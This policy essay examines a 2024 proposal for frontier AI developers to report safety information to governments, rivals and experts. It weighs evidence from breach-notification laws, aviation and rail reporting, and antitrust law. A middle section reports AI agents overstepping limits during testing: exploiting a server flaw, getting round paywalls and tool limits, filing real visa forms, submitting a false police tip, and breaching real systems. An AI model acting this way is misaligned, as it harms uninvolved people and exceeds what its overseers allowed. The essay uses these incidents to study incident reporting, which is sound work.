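# Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development: a proposal for sharing safety information

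## The proposal and the case for reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models share safety-critical information with governments, other developers and independent domain experts. This is information about a model's development, risks and safeguards that others need in order to manage those risks. The experts would come from academia and civil society, and would advise governments and developers.

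"Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development" concerns frontier models, which it defines as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. Because the definition is based on capability and risk, not size, somebody has to judge which models qualify.

Kolt and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 3 April 2024 and published it that October in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. The ten authors came from universities (Toronto, Oxford, MIT), policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Google DeepMind. Two worked at Google DeepMind, and the lead author, Noam Kolt, gave a Toronto address but did the work at Google DeepMind. Three of the ten therefore wrote from inside a company that would have to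 report under the proposal. They were well placed to know what a developer can realistically share, and their employer had an interest in the terms.

Several leading developers had already promised the US government reports on what their systems could and could not do, and a 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act were adding legal reporting duties. "Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development" found that a record of anything short of actual harm was missing. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from systems already in use. It did not track vulnerabilities, risks that developers anticipated, or near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

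Near misses matter because there are so many of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a database that records only harms leaves out most of the incidents people could learn from. It also leaves out dangerous abilities that developers discover in testing, before release.

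More than two years later, the gap remains wide. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Three goals and the argument behind them

Kolt and colleagues propose three goals for reporting. The first is risk awareness. People in companies and governments should know how these models fail, and they need to keep updating that knowledge because new capabilities often appear unpredictably.

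"Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development" also expects reporting to improve industry practice in two ways. A developer that hears about a competitor's discovery can revise its own safety policy, emergency plans or customer screening. Reports would also expose careless developers to scrutiny, giving companies a reason not to skimp on testing in order to release sooner. There is more tension between this pressure and learning from competitors than the paper suggests.

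The remaining goal is regulatory visibility, because policymakers cannot choose sensible rules for AI development without knowing what developers are building. "Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development" cites early drafts of the EU AI Act, which failed to address foundation models at all. If a developer reported a new biological capability, national security experts in government could propose further tests or controls.

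The authors do not lay out their case as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. Managing the risks of frontier models takes current, reliable information about them.
2. Developers hold much of that information.
3. Reporting would move it to people who can act on it.
4. Those people, and the developers themselves, would then act better than they otherwise would.

Few people would dispute the need for information, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats that need as a reason to begin with rules that make AI risks easier to identify and study. A reporting duty does this without banning anything. Governments often hear that they should wait for strong evidence before they regulate AI, and they could wait a long time if nobody has a duty to look for the evidence or hand it over. The paper notes that calls for evidence helped delay regulation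 in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels.

### Do developers have the information, and would it arrive?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that AI companies have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. This is clearly true of training methods and unreleased models, but less clear for harm after release. Wei and Heim compare this to pesticides, where knowledge of injuries is scattered among farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state agencies. Someone harmed by a chatbot may never tell the company that made it, and a system that collects reports only from developers would then miss the case.

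A developer can also lack information because it preferred not to have it. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, drew on the history of industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to sort the ways in which firms can obstruct knowledge of risk. They found four:

- **Generation:** a firm influences what research takes place and how.
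- **Visibility:** it controls who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside.
- **Credibility:** it shapes how others interpret the evidence and how far they trust it.
- **Acknowledgment:** it avoids or limits recognition that a risk exists.

These practices weaken the case for reporting in different ways. A company that never runs a test can truthfully say it has nothing to report. If a bad result stays within one small team, the staff who write the report may leave it out in good faith. Even a complete report doesn't prevent the last two practices, since the company can report its findings and then try to persuade everyone that the test was unrealistic.

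*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. A duty to report might have brought the internal findings out decades before the lawsuits did. It would not by itself have stopped the campaign to cast doubt on the harm, and the report concludes that transparency also needs independent verification.

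Kolt and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and that developers may misreport, by accident or on purpose. They propose legal sanctions and independent auditors to counter misreporting. But none of their mechanisms requires developers to run tests, a gap that Ezell and Bucknall's work exposes. Ezell and Bucknall discuss seven kinds of remedy, including mandatory experiments, risk assessments by outsiders and protection for whistleblowers. Additions like these would make it much easier to believe that reporting would convey the important information, because without them the reports would be most informative about the companies that least need watching.

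### Would anyone act better for having it?

Receiving information often changes little. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of the machines on the internet within a day. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses long before, but policymakers had concentrated on individual incidents and had not addressed the structural problems. Kolt and colleagues accept that governments would have to develop the skill to use the information they receive, and that this will take time and talent.

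The strongest quantitative evidence for reporting comes from data breach laws, which require a company to give notice when someone steals personal data from it. Wei and Heim cite a finding that consumers made, on average, 10.1% fewer identity-theft complaints where companies had to tell the state's attorney general about a breach. They also cite a finding that data-breach complaints fell by 13.1% where states closed a loophole that had let companies leave thefts of encrypted data unreported even when the thief also took the key.

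The original study, Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024), reports slightly lower figures in its published version, 9.58% and 11.46%. Both measure reports of identity theft, not complaints about breaches themselves. Wei and Heim may have used an earlier version, since Kesari's August 2022 draft put another effect at 4%, compared with about 5% in the published article.

Every US state has a breach law, but the states passed them at different times and with different provisions. Kesari used this variation to estimate the effects of particular provisions. He compared the states that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it, choosing the weights so that the mix followed the adopters' rate of identity-theft reports before the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates afterwards.

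| Provision in the breach law | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| Notice to a state regulator as well | −9.58% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.32% |
| Notice when encrypted data goes missing with its key | −11.46% |
| Consumers' right to sue | −3.40% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.91% |

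The larger effect of telling a regulator is consistent with the 2024 proposal, which sends reports to recipients with expertise and power rather than to the public. It is unclear why telling a regulator works. Companies may fear an investigation, or officials may be better at getting warnings to consumers. Kesari doubts that damage to reputation has much effect.

The bottom row suggests that more reporting is not always better. One explanation Kesari offers is that a company that can avoid giving notice by showing that the risk is low has to investigate first, and may tighten its security in the process.

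Other researchers disagree with parts of this. Kesari notes that Sullivan and Maniff also found less identity theft where companies had to notify regulators, but more of it under encryption rules. Greenwood and Vaaler found that breach laws had no effect on either breaches or identity theft. The result on regulators is therefore the better supported of the two that Wei and Heim cite. Applying it to AI is still partly an assumption, because nobody could run the same study on the harms that most worry Kolt and colleagues. Those harms are rare or have not happened, whereas identity theft is common enough to count each year.

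### Learning against accountability

Kolt and colleagues want reports to teach developers and to put pressure on careless ones, but Wei and Heim give a reason to doubt that one system can do both. They are writing about incident reporting in general, not the 2024 paper, which Heim co-wrote. After reviewing nine American industries and the research on them, they report that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. An agency that wants to learn from mistakes has to make them safe to admit, usually by keeping reports confidential and not issuing fines, but it needs names and penalties to hold companies responsible. Companies will not volunteer many of their mistakes if the reports go straight to an agency that can fine them.

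American aviation avoided this problem by having one agency collect reports and another regulate. Airline staff can report errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federal Aviation Administration handed to NASA, an agency that does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The model does not transfer easily to other industries. NASA also runs a version for railways, but only 23 of some 800 American railroad companies took part. For AI, the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper gives an example that combines an aviation-style voluntary scheme for learning with a separate channel for citizens' reports that could lead to regulatory audits.

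The proposal leaves some room for such a split. Kolt and colleagues would let developers stay anonymous to competitors and outside experts while trusted government recipients see their names. They suggest that different agencies might receive different information, and they mention safe harbours, which shield a company from some liability for what it reports. These measures address developers' fear of embarrassment in front of rivals fairly well, but their fear of the government less well. Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to have, among other qualities, the legal authority to carry out policy responses. NASA has no such authority over airlines, which is a large part of why people trust it with their mistakes. Serving both goals would probably take two government recipients, one to learn and one to enforce, with a rule about what they may share with each other. The proposal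 is compatible with this arrangement but doesn't specify it.

### Information sharing and incident reporting

In the paper, "reporting" also covers two activities that the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats separately. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments that is usually voluntary and doesn't depend on a particular event. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. The Forum, an industry body whose six members include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that companies will limit what they say in an exchange if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. Its criticism concerns mechanisms that mix the two activities, not Kolt and colleagues'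 paper.

The worry is reasonable, though it comes from an organisation whose members would bear the duties. The Forum offers little evidence for voluntary sharing. Its members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum says the first year brought concrete safety and security improvements, but it gives no figures. An outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found unclear details about how members had carried out and used the agreement.

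One argument for the broader word is that much of what governments need fits neither definition. Officials may want to know about an upcoming training run or the results of pre-release tests, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the information would flow only one way. The same goes for information about models that a company uses only in-house, the subject of *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Still, the Forum's distinction points to something the proposal leaves unfinished. Kolt and colleagues ask whether a date or a capability threshold should trigger disclosure, and whether the timing should differ between recipients, but they settle neither question.

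Kolt and colleagues list near misses in the same entry as deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing because it fears that broad reporting duties would obscure the serious cases and discourage early warnings. Wei and Heim point out that other industries often handle near misses and actual harms through the same system. They would allow even mandatory reporting of near misses, provided that nobody is punished for reporting one.

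## What would be reported, and to whom

Kolt and colleagues sort safety-critical information into three categories that determine who receives it. Governments would receive all of it, while independent domain experts and the other developers in the scheme would receive everything except the details of how a company builds and deploys its models.

| Category | What developers would report | Documents | Recipients |
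|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current systems, current and upcoming training runs, present and expected uses | Model cards for existing models and for models still in development | Governments |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, dangerous capabilities | Test results with their code and data, records of all safety incidents, threat intelligence, impact assessments | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
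| Mitigations | Alignment methods, safeguards against misuse, security standards, internal governance | Descriptions of technical safeguards, documents that set up the company's safety structures | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

The development and deployment category is the most intrusive. A model card is normally a short document on what a model is for, how its developer trained it and how well it performs. Kolt and colleagues want cards for unfinished models too, with details of data collection, maintenance plans and who sponsors the computing power. Developers would also tell governments about upcoming training runs, including the architecture and the reward functions (the scores a model learns to maximise in training). Outsiders could not learn most of this by testing the finished product.

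An appendix details what developers would report about cybersecurity. They would tell governments which hardware and software they train on, which known weaknesses those components have, where the data centres are, and whether they intend the model for offensive hacking. Under risks and harms, they would report evidence that a model can write malware, find software flaws or copy itself, and any incident in which someone used it to break into a network. They would also write a complete report if anyone stole or leaked the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

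Developers already publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers hacking operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals used its Claude models. The company wrote that it hoped other developers would recognise similar patterns on their own platforms.

The mitigations category includes cases where a safeguard failed or was never put in place, which companies have less reason to advertise. Anthropic disclosed such a lapse in a risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors rather than by Anthropic. A setting meant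 for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Competitors that read this can check their own contractor platforms for the same fault, which is the kind of learning the proposal is meant to produce.

### Who is fit to receive it

Kolt and colleagues ask for four qualities in a government recipient:

1. information security, so that sensitive material does not leak;
2. technical competence to analyse the reports;
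3. governance capacity, meaning the resources and legal authority to respond;
4. independence, so that the response is systematic and impartial.

Independent experts need strong information security too. They should also have deep expertise in a field relevant to the risks, especially one where government's own knowledge is weak, and a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways somebody could break or abuse a system. Besides receiving reports, they would advise governments on what developers should have to report.

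The paper's main candidate to receive reports in the United States was the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also listed the White House science office, the National Security Council, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Federal Trade Commission. For Britain it named the UK AI Safety Institute. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

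US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, had jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, so the obvious gap was legal authority rather than technical competence. Neither institute was set up as a regulator, and each would have had to rely on some other part of government for the third quality. No single body on the list clearly had all four qualities.

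### An unstable boundary

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate what only governments receive from what everyone in the scheme receives. An advanced alignment technique, for example, is both a capability of the model and a safeguard, so it could belong in either category. They don't offer a definition, and refer readers to the two appendices for illustration.

The same difficulty arises in the appendices. Under the biosecurity appendix, evaluations of a model's biological science capability, such as its skill at designing experiments, go only to governments, while results of biorisk evaluations go to all three groups. But skill at designing experiments is dual-use, because it can help both a vaccine laboratory and someone who intends harm. A company that wanted to keep an awkward result from its competitors could therefore call the test a science evaluation and have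 a decent argument for doing so.

Training data has the same problem. Only governments would see the list of biology data used to train a model, but developers and experts would learn which dual-use datasets the company had chosen to include or leave out. In cybersecurity, only governments would get the list of known weaknesses in a developer's components, but everyone in the scheme would get the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), which may well reveal the same weaknesses.

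The problem seems to be that Kolt and colleagues decided who should receive which information by asking what would protect trade secrets, and commercial value is a poor guide to danger. A training recipe may be very valuable to a rival company but useless to a terrorist. Evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen could be far more useful to the terrorist than to the rival, yet the proposal would share it more widely than the recipe.

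This is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. Kolt and colleagues foresee that outsiders might intercept reports, or that the intended recipients might misuse them. They rely mainly on secure channels and careful choice of recipients to prevent this. They also suggest that a developer might tell only some government agencies about dangerous dual-use capabilities. It would be odd for a developer to withhold this information from a government department but send it to competitors.

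There is still a good reason to tell competitors something, because a company about to train a similar model needs to know what to test for and can often learn that from the conclusion alone. Anthropic's public *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the company's results on several biological risk tests, including virology tasks. Publishing scores like these warns other developers without teaching anyone a method. The underlying code and data, which Kolt and colleagues also want in the documentation, could reveal far more.

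Wei and Heim also say that sharing details of security vulnerabilities, and perhaps of misuse, carries risks, but that sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. Sorting information by level of detail would probably work better than the present categories. Conclusions would go to everyone in the scheme, and methods only to the few people who need to check them.

### A visa form and a murder tip

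In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described four things Claude did in testing and internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

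A State Department official said that a model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form, as Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department had processed none of them. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the applications were incomplete and that the model had filed them after practice environments failed to load.

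In the other case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a test in which it had to invent and perform tasks on random web pages. It landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to claim it had seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

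Both events belong under risks and harms, most naturally as near misses, since nobody acted on the applications or the tip. A full report would also use the other two categories. The gap in the instructions and Anthropic's decision to switch off live internet access for its internal evaluations belong under mitigation, and details of how the company trained the model belong under development.

| Recipient | What it would get under the 2024 proposal |
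|---|---|
| Government recipients | The full record with Anthropic's name on it, the remedies, and details of the model and its training |
| Participating developers | What the model did, why, and how Anthropic responded, possibly without Anthropic's name |
| Independent experts | Much the same as the developers, with the chance to advise government about it |
| The State Department and the Philadelphia police | Nothing, unless a government recipient passed it on |
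| The public | Nothing directly |

The fourth row is the hardest to fit into the proposal. Kolt and colleagues choose government recipients by their ability to handle sensitive material, and a city police department would be unlikely to qualify, even though it was the body with a false witness statement in its records. Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House, but the proposal has no separate step for telling the people affected. It also doesn't protect their identity. Incident records would include the "actors involved", and while Kolt and colleagues would let a developer hide its name from competitors, they don't mention doing the same for an organisation whose website turned out to be easy to abuse.

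Other developers would have received useful information, because anyone who tests AI agents on the live web could have written the same instructions. There is some evidence that they would act on it. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached real systems during safety testing, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had also reached real systems, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Because OpenAI's disclosure was public, the episode is better evidence for sharing incidents in general than for sharing them inside a closed group.

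### When the clock starts

Kolt and colleagues consider two triggers for reporting, a date set around a model's release and a capability threshold. Neither fits the false tip, because Anthropic was already selling Claude Haiku 4.5 and filling in a web form is not a dangerous capability. For incidents, the event itself has to trigger the report, and someone then has to decide when the time allowed for reporting begins.

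Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The police heard nine days later, on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A reporting deadline that ran from discovery could have saved at most those nine days. Nearly all of the delay, which the police called unacceptable, came from Anthropic not noticing the tip, and the remedy for that is better monitoring.

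Reporting quickly can also mean missing incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose its July findings quickly and so relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of test runs. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff came across those runs and found another break-in, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. The discovery also supports involving independent experts, since preparing records for METR led staff to the break-in.

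On this evidence, governments should be told earlier than other developers and experts. Government and the organisations affected need a brief early notice, even if parts of it later prove wrong. Other developers mostly need to know the cause, which takes longer to establish. Lawmakers have since set their own deadlines, but these can only take effect once someone has noticed the event.

### Failures that developers do not see

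Anthropic could find the false tip because it had run the test and kept the logs, but often a developer has done neither. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on one of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice. Under the 2024 proposal the institute would receive incident reports but have no role in writing them.

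The list of reporters also omits users and deployers (the businesses that build a model into their own products). Wei and Heim found that some developers give users no way to report harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened. A scheme that relies on developers would have the same gaps. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report to a regulator, especially one with the power to act.

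Models with openly available weights are a harder case. Kolt and colleagues include the developers of these models, and mention Meta and EleutherAI. But once people run a model on their own machines, its developer usually can't see what they do with it. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reporting to extend across the whole deployment supply chain. They point to June 2026 work by University of Toronto researchers showing that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

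Matias and Zhang are criticising New York's RAISE Act, not the 2024 paper, and part of their criticism does not apply to it. They object to rules that select models by the computing power used in training, because such rules cannot account for what an AI agent is free to do once deployed. Kolt and colleagues instead define frontier models by capability and risk. The point about open weights still applies in full, and so does a worry about agents. A modest model with access to a company's payment system may do more damage than a better one in a chat window, and the modest model's developer might not count as a frontier developer.

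Letting more people report would bring in many trivial and duplicate reports, and a scheme built to guard secrets about dangerous capabilities is poorly suited to receiving them. Wei and Heim therefore propose running several systems, each for a different group. The confidential exchange among developers, governments and experts would stay much as Kolt and colleagues designed it, and everyone else would use a separate, more open channel.

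The proposed scheme would not settle what the public gets to know. Anthropic (2026) publishes summaries of its models' capabilities, safety tests and safeguards on its Transparency Hub website, but the company chooses what goes into them. Information hazards are a real reason to keep the public out of the scheme, but a weak one for the visa applications and the false tip, which taught nobody how to do anything dangerous. The public learned which agencies were involved because officials in Washington and Philadelphia were willing to talk.

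## Why developers would take part

Under the proposal, companies would report their own failures to competitors and the government. Kolt and colleagues expect four worries to discourage developers from taking part, and they offer a remedy for each.

| Worry | Remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors could exploit trade secrets | Differential disclosure | Some information is both a trade secret and a safety matter |
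| Reports could damage the company's reputation | Anonymised reports for competitors and experts | Readers may guess which company wrote a report |
| Reports could lead to lawsuits or penalties | A legal safe harbour | Only legislation can provide it |
| Rivals may stay out and avoid the same exposure | Reciprocity, and refundable payments held as a bond | Somebody has to check what each company contributes |

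Differential disclosure means giving different recipients different parts of the same information. After a safety incident, competitors would learn about the hazardous use but not about the model's architecture, training data or computing power. Anonymity is a weaker protection because, as Kolt and colleagues admit, readers could sometimes identify a company from the tests it describes. With so few frontier developers, this would probably happen often.

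Kolt and colleagues propose that if governments made reporting a legal duty, they should also give officials the funding to protect and analyse the reports, and use penalties and approved auditors to deter misreporting. These measures would make the reports more useful, but they don't give companies a reason to report voluntarily.

Liability is the biggest weakness of the voluntary version. Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale also advised AI companies to think carefully before making any voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company in a reporting scheme would have many more statements to check.

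### The arithmetic of reciprocity

Under the proposal's reciprocity rule, only developers who contribute information receive it. Kolt and colleagues expect this to encourage companies to take part and to stop outsiders from benefiting for free. But the incentive is weakest for the developer with the most to report, since it would learn less from the exchange than any other participant.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that three developers hold 10, 2 and 2 reports. A developer gains 1 from each report it receives and loses 0.5 for each one it shares, through embarrassment, legal risk and staff time.

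| What the companies do | Net gain, largest developer | Net gain, each smaller developer | Reports in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share everything | 4 − 5 = −1 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 14 |
| The largest stays out | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 |
| Each shares a single report | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 |

The largest developer would lose 5 and gain 4, so it stays out, and the pool falls from 14 reports to 4. With these values, any company that holds more than two-thirds of all the reports would lose if everyone took part. Reciprocity should therefore work much better among several developers of similar size than in a group where one company has most of the experience.

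The bottom row is possible because Kolt and colleagues require a contribution but set no minimum for its quantity or quality. After the first report, each extra one brings a company no further benefit and lowers its payoff by 0.5. Each company therefore does best by submitting one uninformative report and receiving whatever the others have sent. If all three do this, the pool is even smaller than when the largest developer stays out.

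The other remedies could partly solve these problems. Anonymity and safe harbours lower the cost of each report, and the largest developer would join once that cost fell below 0.4. The bond could deter token reports. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed 4.5, which is what the largest developer saves by giving one report instead of ten.

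Withheld reports would also be hard to detect. From outside, a company that hides eight of its ten reports looks the same as one that only ever had two. Finding the hidden reports would take an auditor, and Kolt and colleagues mention auditors only in the legal version of the proposal. American developers may soon have auditors anyway. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

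The example is too pessimistic in assuming that the largest developer gains nothing when its rivals become safer, because a disaster at a small company could lead to strict rules for the whole industry. If the largest developer gained slightly more than 0.05 each time a rival received one of its reports, sharing all ten would be worth it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The closest thing to the proposal in practice is the sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, they share three categories of information, and only with one another:

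- flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards);
- threats from people trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

This is much narrower than what Kolt and colleagues propose. It leaves out upcoming training runs, and an AI agent that sends a false tip to the police doesn't fit easily into any of its categories.

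The Frontier Model Forum's agreement includes a useful list, missing from the proposal, of nine ways recipients may use shared information, including testing models, improving safeguards and detecting threats. The list should reassure a company that fears a rival will use its report to build a better product, though the limits may be hard to enforce. For example, recipients may generate training data to fix known safety gaps, and it would be hard to prove that the data had not also improved the model in other ways.

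The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. The update doesn't show how much each member contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether any sent only token reports.

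Governments and independent experts, two of the three recipient groups in the 2024 proposal, have not taken part in the pilot. The Forum planned to bring in other frontier companies first, and in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments. Officials have had to make separate arrangements. That same month, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Reciprocity played no visible part in that deal, which suggests that a direct request from a government can be enough to get developers to cooperate.

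The Forum's membership is almost the reverse of that in the invented example. The big companies belong, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that no startups or smaller companies do, and neither does Musk's company. Smaller developers probably have the most to learn, but they have fewer lawyers to check what they may share.

Developers may get other places to share safety information. A group backed by the chipmaker Nvidia plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. A second exchange could reach companies that the Forum doesn't. It could also divide the shared information between two exchanges, which would give each company less reason to contribute to either.

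Outside ratings give little reason to expect companies to go much further unprompted. Wei and Heim cite the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that developers are unwilling to reveal much about their models and the data behind them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 assessment found it unclear how the Forum's agreement works. Both ratings predate the Forum's first-year results, and the index measures what companies publish, so a company could score poorly and still be candid with its competitors in private.

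### Antitrust law

Kolt and colleagues' list of worries leaves out antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. According to Just Security's article, fear of antitrust is a central reason why AI developers don't collaborate more on security. Company lawyers can't easily assure a researcher that contacting a counterpart at a rival is safe, and a formal opinion from the authorities often takes months.

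The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, gave Congress the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another developer's model. He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation by Chinese companies, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article's writers have a stake in the argument because they developed a legislative proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors of the current bill.

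The largest companies also appear able to cooperate without a new law. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, and that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies also want to set up a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Antitrust law may be more of an obstacle to quick, informal contact between researchers than to projects that executives have approved.

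A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create a safe harbour from antitrust law for companies that exchange information about listed risks, including theft of a model by a foreign adversary, help with weapons, and loss of human control. To claim the protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to deal with such a risk. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information, and the bill would not protect exchanges of price or cost information.

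The bill would also protect agreements to delay a model if the companies notified the Justice Department first. Coordinated delay is much more controversial than sharing information. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for it, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration had called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. These objections are much weaker against an exchange of incident reports, which doesn't keep any product off the market.

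Just Security's article argues that guidance would help but would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. In cybersecurity, for example, the agencies published a reassuring statement in 2014, but Congress still found it necessary to pass a law the following year. Senators have tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

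### Would AI follow aviation or the railways?

Lehane compared the companies' cooperation with aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. But a neutral operator is not enough to bring companies in. NASA runs aviation's confidential reporting system, which has succeeded. It also runs a railway version, but few companies joined, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

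Wei and Heim put aviation's success down partly to the protection that reporters receive, and partly to the regulator's decision to involve the industry early in the design. They give several reasons why AI may turn out more like rail:

- Competition between developers may discourage voluntary reporting.
- Learning from incidents may require technical details that developers have been reluctant to share.
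- General-purpose AI can cause harm in many industries, so reporting would involve far more parties than in aviation.
- Labour unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, and the AI industry has almost none.
- Aviation's regulator works closely with the industry, and in AI a relationship like that could raise fears that the companies had captured their regulator.

Aviation's success is also less encouraging because its two million reports come largely from individuals, such as pilots, who want protection for themselves, while reports under the 2024 proposal would come from companies. The aviation system shows that people will admit mistakes when it is safe to do so, but it is much weaker evidence that their employers will. The railway scheme is the closer comparison because it had to sign up companies.

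The railroad comparison may still be too pessimistic. In the count of 23 railroads out of about 800, a small local line has the same weight as a national carrier. A government that wanted every leading AI developer in a scheme would need to persuade only a handful of firms.

### The price of a safe harbour

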